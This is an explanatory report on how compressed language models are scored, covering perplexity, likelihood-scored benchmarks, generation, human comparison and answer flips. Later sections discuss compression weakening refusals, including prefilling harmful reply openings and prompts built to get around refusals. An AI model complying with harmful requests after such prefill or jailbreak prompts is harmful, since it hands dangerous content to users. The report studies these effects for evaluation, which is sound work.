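# Likelihood Benchmarks and Human Judgement in Testing Compressed Language Models

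## How models are compressed, scored and rated

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text using billions of numbers, called weights, which its developers set by training. Any machine that runs the model must hold the weights in memory and read them again for each piece of text it produces. Compression reduces the memory or computation needed to run a trained model. The main methods are quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning, which sets some weights to zero or removes whole parts of the network.

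*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) describes a common practice in which developers report accuracy on a few benchmarks and treat a compressed model that keeps its accuracy as an equivalent replacement for the baseline. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) compares compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a freely downloadable chat model with eight billion 16-bit weights. One 4-bit version took up 69% less space, generated text nearly twice as fast on the same server, and averaged 69.15 points on five benchmarks, against 69.47 for the baseline. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a given text, was 7.56 against 7.32. Under the common practice, developers would accept this version as a replacement. However, many of these scores are computed on text that someone else wrote, while users read what the model writes.

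A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. After "The cat sat on the", the token "mat" might get 0.3 and "floor" 0.2, with tens of thousands of others sharing the rest. The model computes these probabilities through a long series of layers, most of which multiply a list of input numbers x (the activations) by a table of weights W. Compression changes W and sometimes the precision of x, which slightly shifts each layer's output and the final probabilities.

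### Quantization

The simplest method is rounding with a scale factor. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, give it in this form, where N is the number of bits:

scale = (largest absolute weight) / (2^(N−1) − 1)

stored integer = round(weight / scale)

For example, if four weights are 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04 and N = 4, the scale is the largest weight divided by 2³ − 1, which is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1. Dividing each weight by the scale and rounding gives the stored integers 7, −3, 1 and 0. When the model runs, the software multiplies these integers by the scale and gets 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0. Rounding has changed three of the four weights, and the smallest has become 0.

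One large weight makes this much worse. If 2.80 replaces 0.70, the scale rises to 0.4. The integers become 7, −1, 0 and 0, so −0.33 comes back as −0.40 and both small weights come back as 0. The usual remedy is to divide the weights into blocks and give each block its own scale, so that an outlier affects only the weights in its block. Marchisio and colleagues name 128 weights as a common block size. Smaller blocks are more accurate but take more memory. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) calculate in *QLoRA* that a 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight. In the standard approximation that Kurt sets out, each bit added to the weights cuts the variance of the rounding error to about a quarter.

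Storing weights in fewer bits also speeds up text generation, because a chip producing one token at a time spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) timed a seven-billion-weight model on a desktop graphics card. It took 10 milliseconds to process a 200-token prompt and 310 milliseconds to generate 20 tokens.

Plain rounding works tolerably at 8 bits but can fail badly below that. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) tested it on OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion weights. Rounding to 4 bits raised perplexity from 8.34 to 10.54, and rounding to 3 bits raised it into the thousands. The paper's own method, also called GPTQ, rounds each layer's weights column by column and, after each step, adjusts the weights not yet rounded to keep the layer's output close to the original. With this method, perplexity was 8.37 at 4 bits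 and 8.68 at 3 bits. To measure how close the output is, GPTQ runs sample text, called calibration data, through the network. Frantar and colleagues used 128 random excerpts from web pages.

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) is based on the observation that about 1% of the weights matter far more than the rest and can be identified by the size of the activations they multiply. AWQ enlarges those weights before rounding and shrinks their inputs by the same factor. This keeps the product the same but reduces the relative rounding error on the important weights. When Lin and colleagues doubled the weights in the top 1% of channels in a 3-bit model, perplexity fell from 23.54 to 11.92, compared with 10.86 for the 16-bit baseline.

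The software library bitsandbytes includes two more methods. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) introduced the first, LLM.int8(), in the paper of the same name. It handles more than 99.9% of values in 8 bits and keeps the few dimensions with extreme activations in 16 bits. The second, NF4, comes from *QLoRA*. It is a 4-bit format whose 16 levels are closer together near zero, where most weights lie.

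GGUF is a file format used by llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. It supports many kinds of quantization, such as Q4_0 and Q4_K_M. Q4_K_M, the version in the opening example, uses about 4.5 bits per weight, including the scales. A claim about "the 4-bit model" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the version. Kurt tested four versions with a nominal width of 4 bits, and their perplexities ranged from 7.56 to 7.74.

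### Pruning

Pruning removes weights instead of rounding them. Unstructured pruning can set weights to zero anywhere in the table, while structured pruning removes whole rows, columns or layers. An intermediate pattern, 2:4, sets two weights in every group of four to zero, because some graphics chips can exploit that regularity.

Pruning a large language model by removing its smallest weights works badly. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and has inputs of size 1, while another is 0.1 and has inputs of size 10. The products are 0.5 and 1.0, so Wanda removes the first weight, which contributes less to the output, whereas pruning by size alone would remove the second.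 *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) presents a method that also changes the remaining weights to make up for those it removes.

How much compression lowers a model's benchmark scores depends on the model's size. When the pruning method Wanda removed half the weights of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, the model's average on seven benchmarks barely changed, from 67.08% to 67.03%. The same pruning lowered the 7-billion-weight version's average from 59.71% to 56.24%.

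### Three scores from one model

**Perplexity.** The tester takes a text that already exists, often a set of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-2, and records at each position how much probability the model gave to the token that really comes next. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of ln p(token | all tokens before it) )

A text's log-likelihood is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities a model gives its tokens. For example, a model might give the five tokens of "The cat sat down.", counting the full stop, probabilities of 0.20, 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.25. Their logarithms are −1.61, −2.30, −0.69, −0.92 and −1.39, which add up to −6.91. The average is −1.38, so the perplexity is exp(1.38), or about 4. A model that split its probability evenly between four tokens at every step, with the correct token always among them, would get the same score. The model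 receives the true preceding tokens at each position, so even if it would have written "dog" instead of "cat", the test continues from "cat".

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives good reason to take likelihood seriously. The study compared 31 public models and found a correlation of about −0.95 between average benchmark scores and the number of bits a model needs to encode each character of fresh text. ("Compression" in the title means compressing text, not models.) Bits per character is the same log-likelihood in other units. The study divided by characters because different models cut text into tokens differently, which makes per-token figures hard to compare. A quantized copy normally keeps its baseline's tokens, so their perplexities can be compared directly. But the 31 models were separately trained and differed widely in ability,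 and the study concentrated on base models, which lack the later training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. A strong trend across such models does not settle whether a difference of 0.24 between a chat model and its own 4-bit copy is harmless.

**Likelihood-scored multiple choice.** Here the tester supplies a question with its possible answers, and the answer with the highest model probability counts as the model's choice. The model writes nothing. In the cloze form, the tester appends each option to the question in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens. An invented example, for the question of how to stop a door squeaking:

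| Option | Tokens | Total log-probability | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| paint it | 2 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| put a few drops of oil on the hinge | 9 | −10.8 | −1.2 |

Values nearer zero mean higher probability. "Paint it" has the higher total, so the model gets the question wrong. Totals penalise long options because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Dividing each total by the option's length, which testers call normalisation, reverses the result, and the model gets the question right. Some test software divides by characters or bytes instead of tokens. Normalisation also introduces a bias towards long options full of predictable words. Dutta and colleagues report normalised accuracy for three well-known tests of this form: PIQA, on everyday physical tasks; HellaSwag, on how a described scene continues; and ARC, on school science.

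In the lettered form, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the tester compares only the probabilities of those four letters as the next token. MMLU, a large exam covering many academic subjects, usually uses this form. If the log-probabilities are −0.9 for A, −1.1 for B, −2.5 for C and −3.0 for D, the probabilities are roughly 0.41, 0.33, 0.08 and 0.05, and the model's answer is A. The remaining 0.13 belongs to other tokens and doesn't affect the score. A model could therefore give most of its probability to a word that begins a refusal and still get full marks, as long as the right letter beat the other three. Because A and B are close in this example, a small disturbance from compression could swap them, producing a flip. Testers can also measure the disturbance directly, as the KL divergence between the original and compressed models' probabilities.

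**Open generation.** The model gets a prompt with no answer options and writes its own answer. At each step the software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next set of probabilities, so the model's earlier words become part of its input. Greedy generation always takes the most probable token. Sampled generation draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.3, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become about 0.79 and 0.21. A setting called top-p keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability. Marchisio and colleagues ran most of their generated tests with a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p of 0.75, and averaged the results over five runs because sampled answers can vary between runs.

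Written answers must then be marked, which a program can sometimes do. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the program extracts the final number and compares it with the answer key. Essays and advice have no answer key, so the tester needs either people or an automated judge, which is a language model or classifier that labels answers and can make errors.

### Blinded human comparison

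In a basic blinded comparison, a person sees one prompt and two unlabeled answers in shuffled order, one from the baseline model and one from the compressed model. Marchisio and colleagues asked raters with native-level command of the language to score each answer on a five-point scale, then to state a weak preference, a strong preference or a tie, though they discouraged ties. Only the preferences counted toward the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred one model's answer.

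Hiding the models' names keeps raters from looking harder for faults in the compressed model's answer. Shuffling the answers guards against a bias towards whichever comes first, which automated judges certainly have. Lin and colleagues, using GPT-4 to compare answers to 80 questions, noticed that it tended to score the first answer higher, so they ran every pair in both orders.

Two identical models should each win half the time, so Marchisio and colleagues report win rates relative to 50%. If the compressed model wins 42 out of 100 comparisons, the reported figure is (42 − 50) / 50, or −16%. This shows a clear preference for the baseline, but it is not directly comparable to a 16% fall in accuracy, which measures a different quantity on a different scale.

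### Two senses of harm

Writers on compression use "harm" in two senses. Marchisio and colleagues use the phrase "harmful effects of quantization" to mean worse answers, such as failed arithmetic or a reply that raters like less. In safety work, the word refers to unsafe or biased answers, such as instructions for a crime or advice that changes with the asker's ethnicity.

Compression can reduce a model's capability without making it less safe, or the reverse. A compressed model may make more arithmetic errors and still decline every dangerous request, or it may write as fluently as before but comply with requests that the baseline refused. The second case is a safety regression, a rise in unsafe or biased behaviour relative to the baseline. A preference test on ordinary prompts would miss it, and even with dangerous prompts, raters asked only which answer is more helpful might favour the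 one that complies. Detecting the change requires a different measurement, such as the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines.

Frantar and colleagues acknowledged this gap in their 2022 ethics statement. They noted that they had judged GPTQ by standard accuracy measures such as perplexity, and called for a thorough study of how compression affects secondary measures, particularly bias. Kurt also warns that perplexity does not fully capture safety-relevant behaviour. None of the five benchmarks behind the scores of 69.15 and 69.47 in the opening example tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the team has learned almost nothing about the second sense of harm.

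### What an "automatic" score contains

It would be convenient if automatic tests were all likelihood tests and human tests were all about writing. Many suites that go by the name "automatic" mix the two. Kurt's is one of them:

| Benchmark | How the score arises | 16-bit | 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 3-bit (Q3_K_S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | probability of listed options | 72.51 | 72.35 | 71.87 |
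| MMLU | probability of listed options | 63.50 | 62.43 | 59.31 |
| TruthfulQA | probability of listed options | 54.79 | 54.49 | 54.08 |
| GSM8K | model writes a solution | 77.63 | 77.41 | 68.31 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | model writes a reply | 78.93 | 79.06 | 73.89 |

At 4 bits, scores on the two written tests hardly changed, and the largest loss, about one point, was on MMLU, where the model writes nothing. At 3 bits, scores on the written tests fell by nine and five points, while those on HellaSwag and TruthfulQA each fell by less than one. The tests differ in subject as well as form, since GSM8K also requires several steps of arithmetic and HellaSwag does not. The table therefore cannot show that heavy compression harms writing first.

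Comparisons between automatic and human scores need the same care. For Japanese, Marchisio and colleagues compare their raters' verdict with an average of six automatic scores. These are a translated MMLU, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing (MGSM), two measures of translation into and out of English, and two measures of whether the model replies in the language the user wants. Five of the six are based on text the model wrote, so if raters report a larger loss than the average does, likelihood scoring can account for only a small part of the difference. The cause may lie in the raters' prompts, which were harder, or in what people notice and programs do not.

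A study can compare automatic with human evaluation while barely varying whether models are tested by likelihood or by generation. *QLoRA* (Dettmers et al.) comes closer to comparing likelihood with generation, finding that a strong MMLU score does not imply a strong result on a chatbot benchmark, or the reverse. However, the benchmarks also differed in their questions and marking methods, and the paper compared models fine-tuned on different data rather than a baseline and its compressed copy. Isolating the effect of having models write their answers would require giving the same two models the same questions, once with the options listed and once without.

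## Why likelihood can hold steady while the writing gets worse

A short proof that predates large language models shows that low perplexity does not guarantee good writing. It does not settle whether compressing a model makes its writing worse while perplexity stays low, and some of the arguments that this happens are weaker than they look.

### A model that mostly writes noise

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, describe a generator that combines two models. One time in 100 it draws its sample from a good model p, and the other 99 times from a bad model q that produces noise. The probability it gives to any sample x is

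0.01 × p(x) + 0.99 × q(x)

The second term cannot be negative, so the total is at least 0.01 × p(x). Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's log-likelihood is at most ln 100, or about 4.61 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), below that of the good model. This limit applies to the whole sample, however long it is.

Theis and colleagues wrote about images, but the arithmetic also holds for text. Over a 1,000-token document, 4.61 nats is 0.0046 nats per token, which multiplies perplexity by exp(0.0046), an increase of less than 0.5%. Mixing Kurt's uncompressed Llama model with 99% noise would raise its perplexity from 7.32 to at most 7.35 on documents of that length. That is still better than the 7.56 of the 4-bit version, which writes sensible text.

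Likelihood can also get worse while the writing improves. The llama.cpp documentation page *Perplexity* notes that fine-tuning typically raises a model's perplexity even though people rate its output more highly.

Real compression damage can differ from this mixture, which makes one hidden choice between two complete models for each document. Rounding instead shifts nearly all the weights slightly, which changes the probabilities at every step.

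The mixture would also work well as a chatbot, because a user's prompt is strong evidence for the good model. Suppose the good model gives each token of the prompt a probability of 1/8, while the noise model spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens. Each token then multiplies the odds in favour of the good model by 6,250. The odds start at 1 to 99, reach 63 to 1 after one token and pass 390,000 to 1 after two, so the reply would contain almost no noise. Theis and colleagues make the same point about tasks such as filling in missing pixels, where the mixture performs nearly as well as the good model alone. Their argument proves that a model can have good likelihood and poor samples, but it gives no evidence about the effects of rounding.

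### Does the noise cancel out?

Dutta and colleagues plotted how quantization changed the log-probability of each token in WikiText-2 and found that the changes were roughly symmetric around zero. They argue that if gains on some tokens offset losses on others, any amount of symmetric noise leaves perplexity unchanged while the text gets worse.

This overlooks the fact that probabilities must add up to one. A model first computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If compression adds a small error e to each logit, the new log-probability of token i is

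new ln p(i) = old ln p(i) + e(i) − ln( sum over all tokens j of p(j) × exp(e(j)) )

The last term rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. When the errors are small, the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities is about half the variance of e, with each token weighted by its old probability. If the errors average zero and are unrelated to which token comes next, the e(i) terms cancel over a long text, leaving the rescaling term, which lowers the average log-likelihood by the average KL divergence.

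Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and compression raises one logit by 0.2 and lowers the other by 0.2. The probabilities become 0.599 and 0.401, with logarithms of −0.513 and −0.913. The average logarithm falls from −0.693 to −0.713. This drop of 0.02 is half the variance of the logit errors (0.04).

To support their argument, Dutta and colleagues added random noise to the log-probabilities of a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. As they increased the noise, perplexity stayed at 5.70, while KL divergence rose to 0.20, then 1.86, then 5.67. Perplexity could have stayed constant only if the noisy values were not rescaled. With rescaling, the weakest noise would have raised it to about 7 and the strongest to more than 1,600. They say it is unclear whether such noise accurately represents compression, though they consider it a good analogy.

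The llama.cpp measurements on WikiText-2 show how far gains and losses cancel out in practice. If they cancelled out, the first column would stay near zero as the second grew.

| Model and version | Rise in average negative log-likelihood | Mean KL divergence | Tokens where both versions have the same top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 8-bit (Q8_0) | 0.0004 | 0.0014 | 97.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, 6-bit (Q6_K) | 0.0035 | 0.0055 | 96.0% |
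| Llama 3 8B, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 0.028 | 0.031 | 91.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, 2-bit (Q2_K) | 0.448 | 0.445 | 71.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 0.014 | 0.013 | 94.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, 2-bit (Q2_K) | 0.103 | 0.109 | 85.6% |

At 4 and 2 bits the two columns nearly match, so very little of the change cancels out. Some cancels out in the 8-bit and 6-bit versions, but their changes are tiny. The changes are also asymmetric. In the 4-bit Llama 3, the worst-affected 1% of tokens each lost at least 19.6 percentage points of probability, while the 1% that gained most each gained at least 12.1.

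The table suggests a better explanation, which is that perplexity does change, but by an amount that looks negligible. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) shows that under weak random noise, the share of positions where the top choice changes grows in proportion to the size of the noise, while KL divergence grows with the square of that size. Noise ten times weaker therefore produces a hundredth of the divergence but still a tenth of the changed choices. The Llama 3 figures fit this pattern well. From 2 bits to 4 bits, KL divergence falls 14-fold, while the share of changed top choices falls less than fourfold, from 28.9% to 8.1%. The 4-bit version has a perplexity only 2.8% above the baseline's, yet its top choice differs at about one position in twelve. The paper also tests how well random noise stands in for compression. At equal KL divergence,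 the noise changed a median of 14% more top choices than real compression did.

Offsetting changes do sometimes occur. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) reports that rounding the model Gemma-2-2B to 7 bits improved its perplexity by 5.65%, even though 18.7% of its active features (patterns of internal activity that a separate tool extracts) had degraded. However, the unrounded model already predicted the test text badly, which left more room for accidental improvement. Its perplexity was 459, or 46 under a more lenient scoring method, compared with 6 or 7 for the Llama models above.

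Rounding can also delete part of the signal rather than add noise to it, because outliers cause small values to round to zero. This happens with both weights and activations. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) studied activations in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*. Two compressed versions of one model differed by only 0.05 nats per token, but the version with more deletion lost 11 percentage points more accuracy on trivia questions.

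### Situations missing from the test text

Perplexity is calculated from the average loss per token, so damage confined to rare contexts barely affects it. If a share f of the tokens occurs in one type of context, and the loss there rises by d nats per token, the average loss rises by f × d.

Suppose one token in 10,000 of the test text belongs to a reply to a harmful request, and compression makes each of those tokens about 150 times less probable, which adds 5 nats to its loss. The average loss per token rises by 0.0005 nats, and perplexity by 0.05%. For Llama 3 8B, that is an increase of about 0.003, less than the statistical uncertainty of 0.005 that llama.cpp reports for the perplexity change of the model's 4-bit version. The real share of such tokens is probably even smaller, close to zero, because encyclopedia articles do not contain users' requests followed by an assistant's replies.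 A model could therefore stop refusing harmful requests altogether without any visible effect on its WikiText-2 score.

There is evidence of a similar effect on factual knowledge. In tests by Sathyanarayanan and Xu, the best-tuned 4-bit settings raised perplexity by 6–16% but lowered accuracy on questions answered from memory by 10–23%. The models mostly lost rare facts. A fact that none of the other models in the study knew was six to eight times as likely to disappear as one they all knew. Perplexity understated this damage, but it correctly predicted which of two settings would lose more answers in 33 of 34 pairs. This result offers little reassurance about how compression affects refusals, which may not depend on the same parts of the model as factual recall.

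Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, offer a geometric version of the coverage argument. They compressed the cache in which a model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens, but left the weights alone. They argue that perplexity reflects the model's whole internal state, while refusal depends on a few directions within it. If those directions carry a hundredth to a thousandth of the average signal strength, the same rounding noise is 100 to 1,000 times more damaging to them. That assumption is the weak point, because they chose the range that would explain their results, such as a model that lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by 3%. Another of their models kept nearly all its refusals while its perplexity rose sharply.

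### Correct text in the test, the model's own text in use

Perplexity tests give a model the correct preceding text at every step, and developers train models mainly on text that people wrote. When a model generates text, it continues from its own words, so an unusual mistake can put it in a situation that its training did not cover. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias.

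*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that if a model makes an average error of ε per token on correct text, its total error over T tokens of its own writing lies between T × ε and T² × ε. The total is at the lower limit if mistakes don't affect later tokens, and at the upper limit if each mistake spoils everything after it. With an error of 0.001 and 500 tokens, the limits are 0.5 and 250, a range too wide to predict how much error will accumulate in practice. In experiments with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per token but only 0.40 with the accumulated error. The first correlation is high almost by definition, but the second supports the claim that perplexity is a poor guide to the error that accumulates during writing.

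Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, describe two ways generated text goes wrong. Searching for the most probable continuation can trap the model in a loop, because each repetition of a phrase makes another more probable. Sampling from all tokens occasionally picks one of the thousands of improbable ones, and the model then has to continue from a strange context. If compression moved 1% of the probability from sensible tokens to nonsensical ones, perplexity would rise by about 1%, but 87% of 200-token replies would contain at least one nonsensical token. Many chatbots avoid most of this problem with top-p sampling, which the paper introduced.

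Mistakes do not always build up. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had a model continue either real text or text it had written itself. Quality scores differed by less than 1%, and the gap stayed small as the opening text grew from 20 to 60 words. Even when the words in the opening were shuffled, the model went back to writing fairly well. They concluded that researchers may have overestimated exposure bias. Neither they nor Arora and colleagues tested compressed models.

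*Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models under extreme compression, at fewer than three bits per weight. After initial training to match the originals on fixed text, the compressed models kept 86% of the originals' performance on likelihood-scored questions, 56% on the mathematics test GSM8K, and 27% and 16% on two mathematics tests that need longer solutions. The 86% overstates how much ability they kept, because versions that failed every written test still kept 56–76% on the likelihood-scored questions, presumably by guessing. But the way the models failed suggests feedback, in which errors in a model's own text lead to further errors. On one of the longer tests, 70% of the smallest compressed model's solutions ended in repetition, compared with 12% of the original's. Further training on text that the compressed model had written itself cut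 this to 17%. That training also rewarded correct answers, so reduced feedback may not account for the whole improvement.

With milder compression, replies change easily without getting worse. If an 8-bit model had a 97.7% chance of choosing the same token as the original at each step, only about 5% of its 128-token replies would match the original's exactly. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found that between 7% and 35% of replies from three 8-bit models matched exactly, although likelihood had hardly changed. The models' overall rates of harmful replies did not change significantly. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models with random noise added to their weights kept their accuracy, including on tests of mathematics and code, as long as KL divergence stayed below 0.01.

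### The first words of a refusal

In most writing, an early change of wording matters little, since "The answer is" and "It is" can lead to the same content. It matters more in refusals, according to Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, it began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

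These openings largely determine the rest of the reply. The base version of the same model, which had received no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. When they started the safety-trained models' replies with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%. Safety training had changed the models' probabilities mostly at the first few tokens, and the probabilities of later tokens stayed close to those of the base model.

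A small change in the probabilities at one token can therefore reverse a whole reply. Suppose a model gives probability 0.52 to starting with "I", which leads to a refusal, and 0.48 to starting with "Sure", which leads to compliance. Under greedy generation, it refuses. If compression lowers the logit of "I" by 0.05 and raises that of "Sure" by 0.05, "Sure" becomes more probable and the model complies. The KL divergence at that token is only about 0.001, and the model's predictions for later tokens, given the same preceding text, need not change.

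The same shift would not change the response of a model that gave "I" a probability of 0.99. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) gives a formula for this effect in reward models, which score answers instead of writing them. If m is the original gap between two options and σ is the typical size of the compression error, the chance that their order reverses is Φ(−|m|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This chance is 31% for a gap of half σ, 2.3% for two σ and 0.1% for three. Across 30 combinations of model and compression method, at least 88.9% of reversals occurred at gaps below two σ. If refusals follow the same pattern, the risk that compression reverses them depends on how many were only slightly more probable than compliance in the original model.

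### What theory cannot show

These arguments don't show how many close calls there will be, which depends on the model, its safety training and the prompts people send. They also don't show whether compression will push the close calls towards compliance or refusal.

Kaya found that compression can make a model either more or less likely to comply with harmful requests. When given the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content more often than the original. On prompts designed to get around refusals, a 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied 10.3 percentage points less often than the original. Kaya then replaced the real rounding errors with random or shuffled errors of the same size. These changed the models' behaviour by up to several points in either direction, but the changes averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed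 the estimated effect. The changes in the compressed models therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding errors, which cannot be inferred from the number of bits or the perplexity. The format that raised Qwen2.5-3B's loss most caused no significant change in the test with supplied openings. llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format did not significantly change either model's behaviour.

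## Unchanged averages that hide changed answers

An accuracy score shows how many questions a model answered correctly, but not which ones. Suppose a baseline model and its compressed copy both score 60% on 100 questions. They may have answered the same 60 correctly, or the copy may have lost 40 of those and gained the 40 that the baseline got wrong. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two models both have accuracy a, the share of questions that both get right can be anywhere from 2a − 1, or zero if that is negative, up to a. The proof gives only the possible range, so researchers have to compare the two models' results question by question to find the actual overlap.

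### Counting flips

In 2024, Dutta and colleagues tested five chat models under six quantization schemes. The models were Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights and Yi with 6 and 34 billion. The schemes were bitsandbytes at 8 and 4 bits, GPTQ at 8 and 4 bits, AWQ at 4 bits, and SmoothQuant, which stores both weights and activations in 8 bits. On seven standard tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA, accuracy usually changed by 0 to 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of the answers on a test flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

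The 13-billion-weight Llama with 4-bit GPTQ is a better example of an unchanged average than that maximum. Its MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.14 points, but 6.49% of its results flipped. The share of changed answers rises to 10% if it includes changes from one wrong answer to another. The maximum comes from the SmoothQuant version of the smallest Llama on MMLU, which also lost 2.36 points of accuracy.

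Harder tests produced more flips. With the 4-bit bitsandbytes method, between 5.7% and 10.9% of results flipped on MMLU, compared with 3.8% to 6.7% on the easier PIQA. Flips also varied between methods with the same bit width. 8-bit GPTQ caused flips on at most 1.4% of MMLU questions, and 8-bit bitsandbytes on up to 4.2%. On GSM8K, where models write out their solutions, the 4-bit Llama 2 70B chat model scored 0.9 points higher than the baseline even though 18.3% of its results had flipped. When the researchers pruned the 13-billion-weight Llama, flips on MMLU rose steadily as they removed more weights or layers, even in the early stages, when accuracy had hardly changed.

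Some answers might change even without compression, because the same model can give slightly different probabilities on different software. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured such changes in two models that Cloudflare built to choose from fixed lists of options. They restarted the server, switched software, changed how many questions the model processed together, and switched one low-level routine. None of these changed more than 0.92% of 2,400 answers. Quantization to 8 bits changed 0.9% to 2.1% of answers, and quantization to 4 bits changed 3.5% to 5.8%. Quantization to 4 bits therefore clearly had a real effect, but the mildest 8-bit format, Q8_0, changed barely more answers than the most disruptive of the other changes.

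They also compared the quantized versions with the baseline on 31,275 questions. NVFP4 in the table below is a 4-bit format for recent Nvidia chips that compresses activations as well as weights.

| Version | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | One wrong answer to another | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B model, Q8_0 | 126 | 104 | 34 | −22 |
| 27B model, Q4_K_M | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 |
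| 27B model, NVFP4 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −202 |
| 9B model, Q4_K_M | 527 | 413 | 168 | −114 |
| 9B model, NVFP4 | 769 | 472 | 185 | −297 |

In the second row, 866 answers flipped, but the number of right answers fell by only six. Quantization did not cause all of the flips, because the compressed version also ran on different software from the baseline. Switching the software alone changed 156 of the 27B model's answers.

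### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

The number of answers that flip from right to wrong is oddly close to the number that flip from wrong to right. On a test with four options, a right answer can change to any of three wrong ones, but a wrong answer can change to only one right one, so random disturbance should remove more right answers than it adds.

Dutta and colleagues explain this with the top margin, the difference in probability between a model's first and second choices. Small disturbances reverse small margins, and wrong answers tend to have smaller margins than right ones. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. The 4-bit bitsandbytes version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

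Accuracy stays the same when the right answers lost equal the right answers gained:

a × c = (1 − a) × w × h

Here a is the baseline's accuracy, c is the share of its right answers that change, w is the share of its wrong answers that change, and h is the chance that a changed wrong answer becomes right. The MMLU figures that Dutta and colleagues published are enough to calculate the h that would keep accuracy constant and the actual h.

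| Model and method | Right answers lost, a × c | Wrong answers changed, (1 − a) × w | h needed | h observed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, GPTQ 4-bit | 3.3% | 6.7% | 49% | 47% | −0.14 |
| Yi 34B, bitsandbytes 8-bit | 1.2% | 2.0% | 61% | 65% | +0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B, bitsandbytes 4-bit | 3.2% | 4.9% | 65% | 50% | −0.78 |
| Llama 2 7B, SmoothQuant 8-bit | 8.0% | 12.9% | 62% | 44% | −2.36 |
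| Yi 34B, GPTQ 4-bit | 4.3% | 4.6% | 94% | 58% | −1.71 |

If changed answers were spread at random over the other three options, h would be 33%. In these five cases it was between 44% and 65%, probably because the right option was often the model's second choice. With h at 33%, the 13-billion-weight Llama in the first row would have lost about one point of accuracy instead of 0.14.

The last row shows that gains and losses need not balance. Yi 34B got three quarters of the questions right, so it had few wrong answers that could become right. To offset the right answers it lost, 94% of the wrong answers that changed would have had to change to the right option.

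Near-ties also help explain why gains and losses balance. If a model's probabilities are accurate, two options with almost equal probabilities are about equally likely to be correct, so swapping them should gain about as many correct answers as it loses. Stronger compression also changes answers where the margin is wider and the first choice is more likely to be right, so it should lose more than it gains. The results for the Cloudflare models fit this explanation well. The 9B baseline gave its first choice a probability below 0.7 on 16% of the questions, and those questions accounted for 90% of the answers that Q4_K_M changed. NVFP4 changed more answers on which the baseline was confident, and its losses exceeded its gains by much more.

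The effect is even clearer on a test with only two options, where every changed answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In *The Vulnerability Window*, the chat model Qwen2.5-7B judged which of two answers was better. Rounding it to 4 bits changed 6.37% of its decisions, but its accuracy rose by only 0.07 points because 94 decisions went from right to wrong and 96 from wrong to right.

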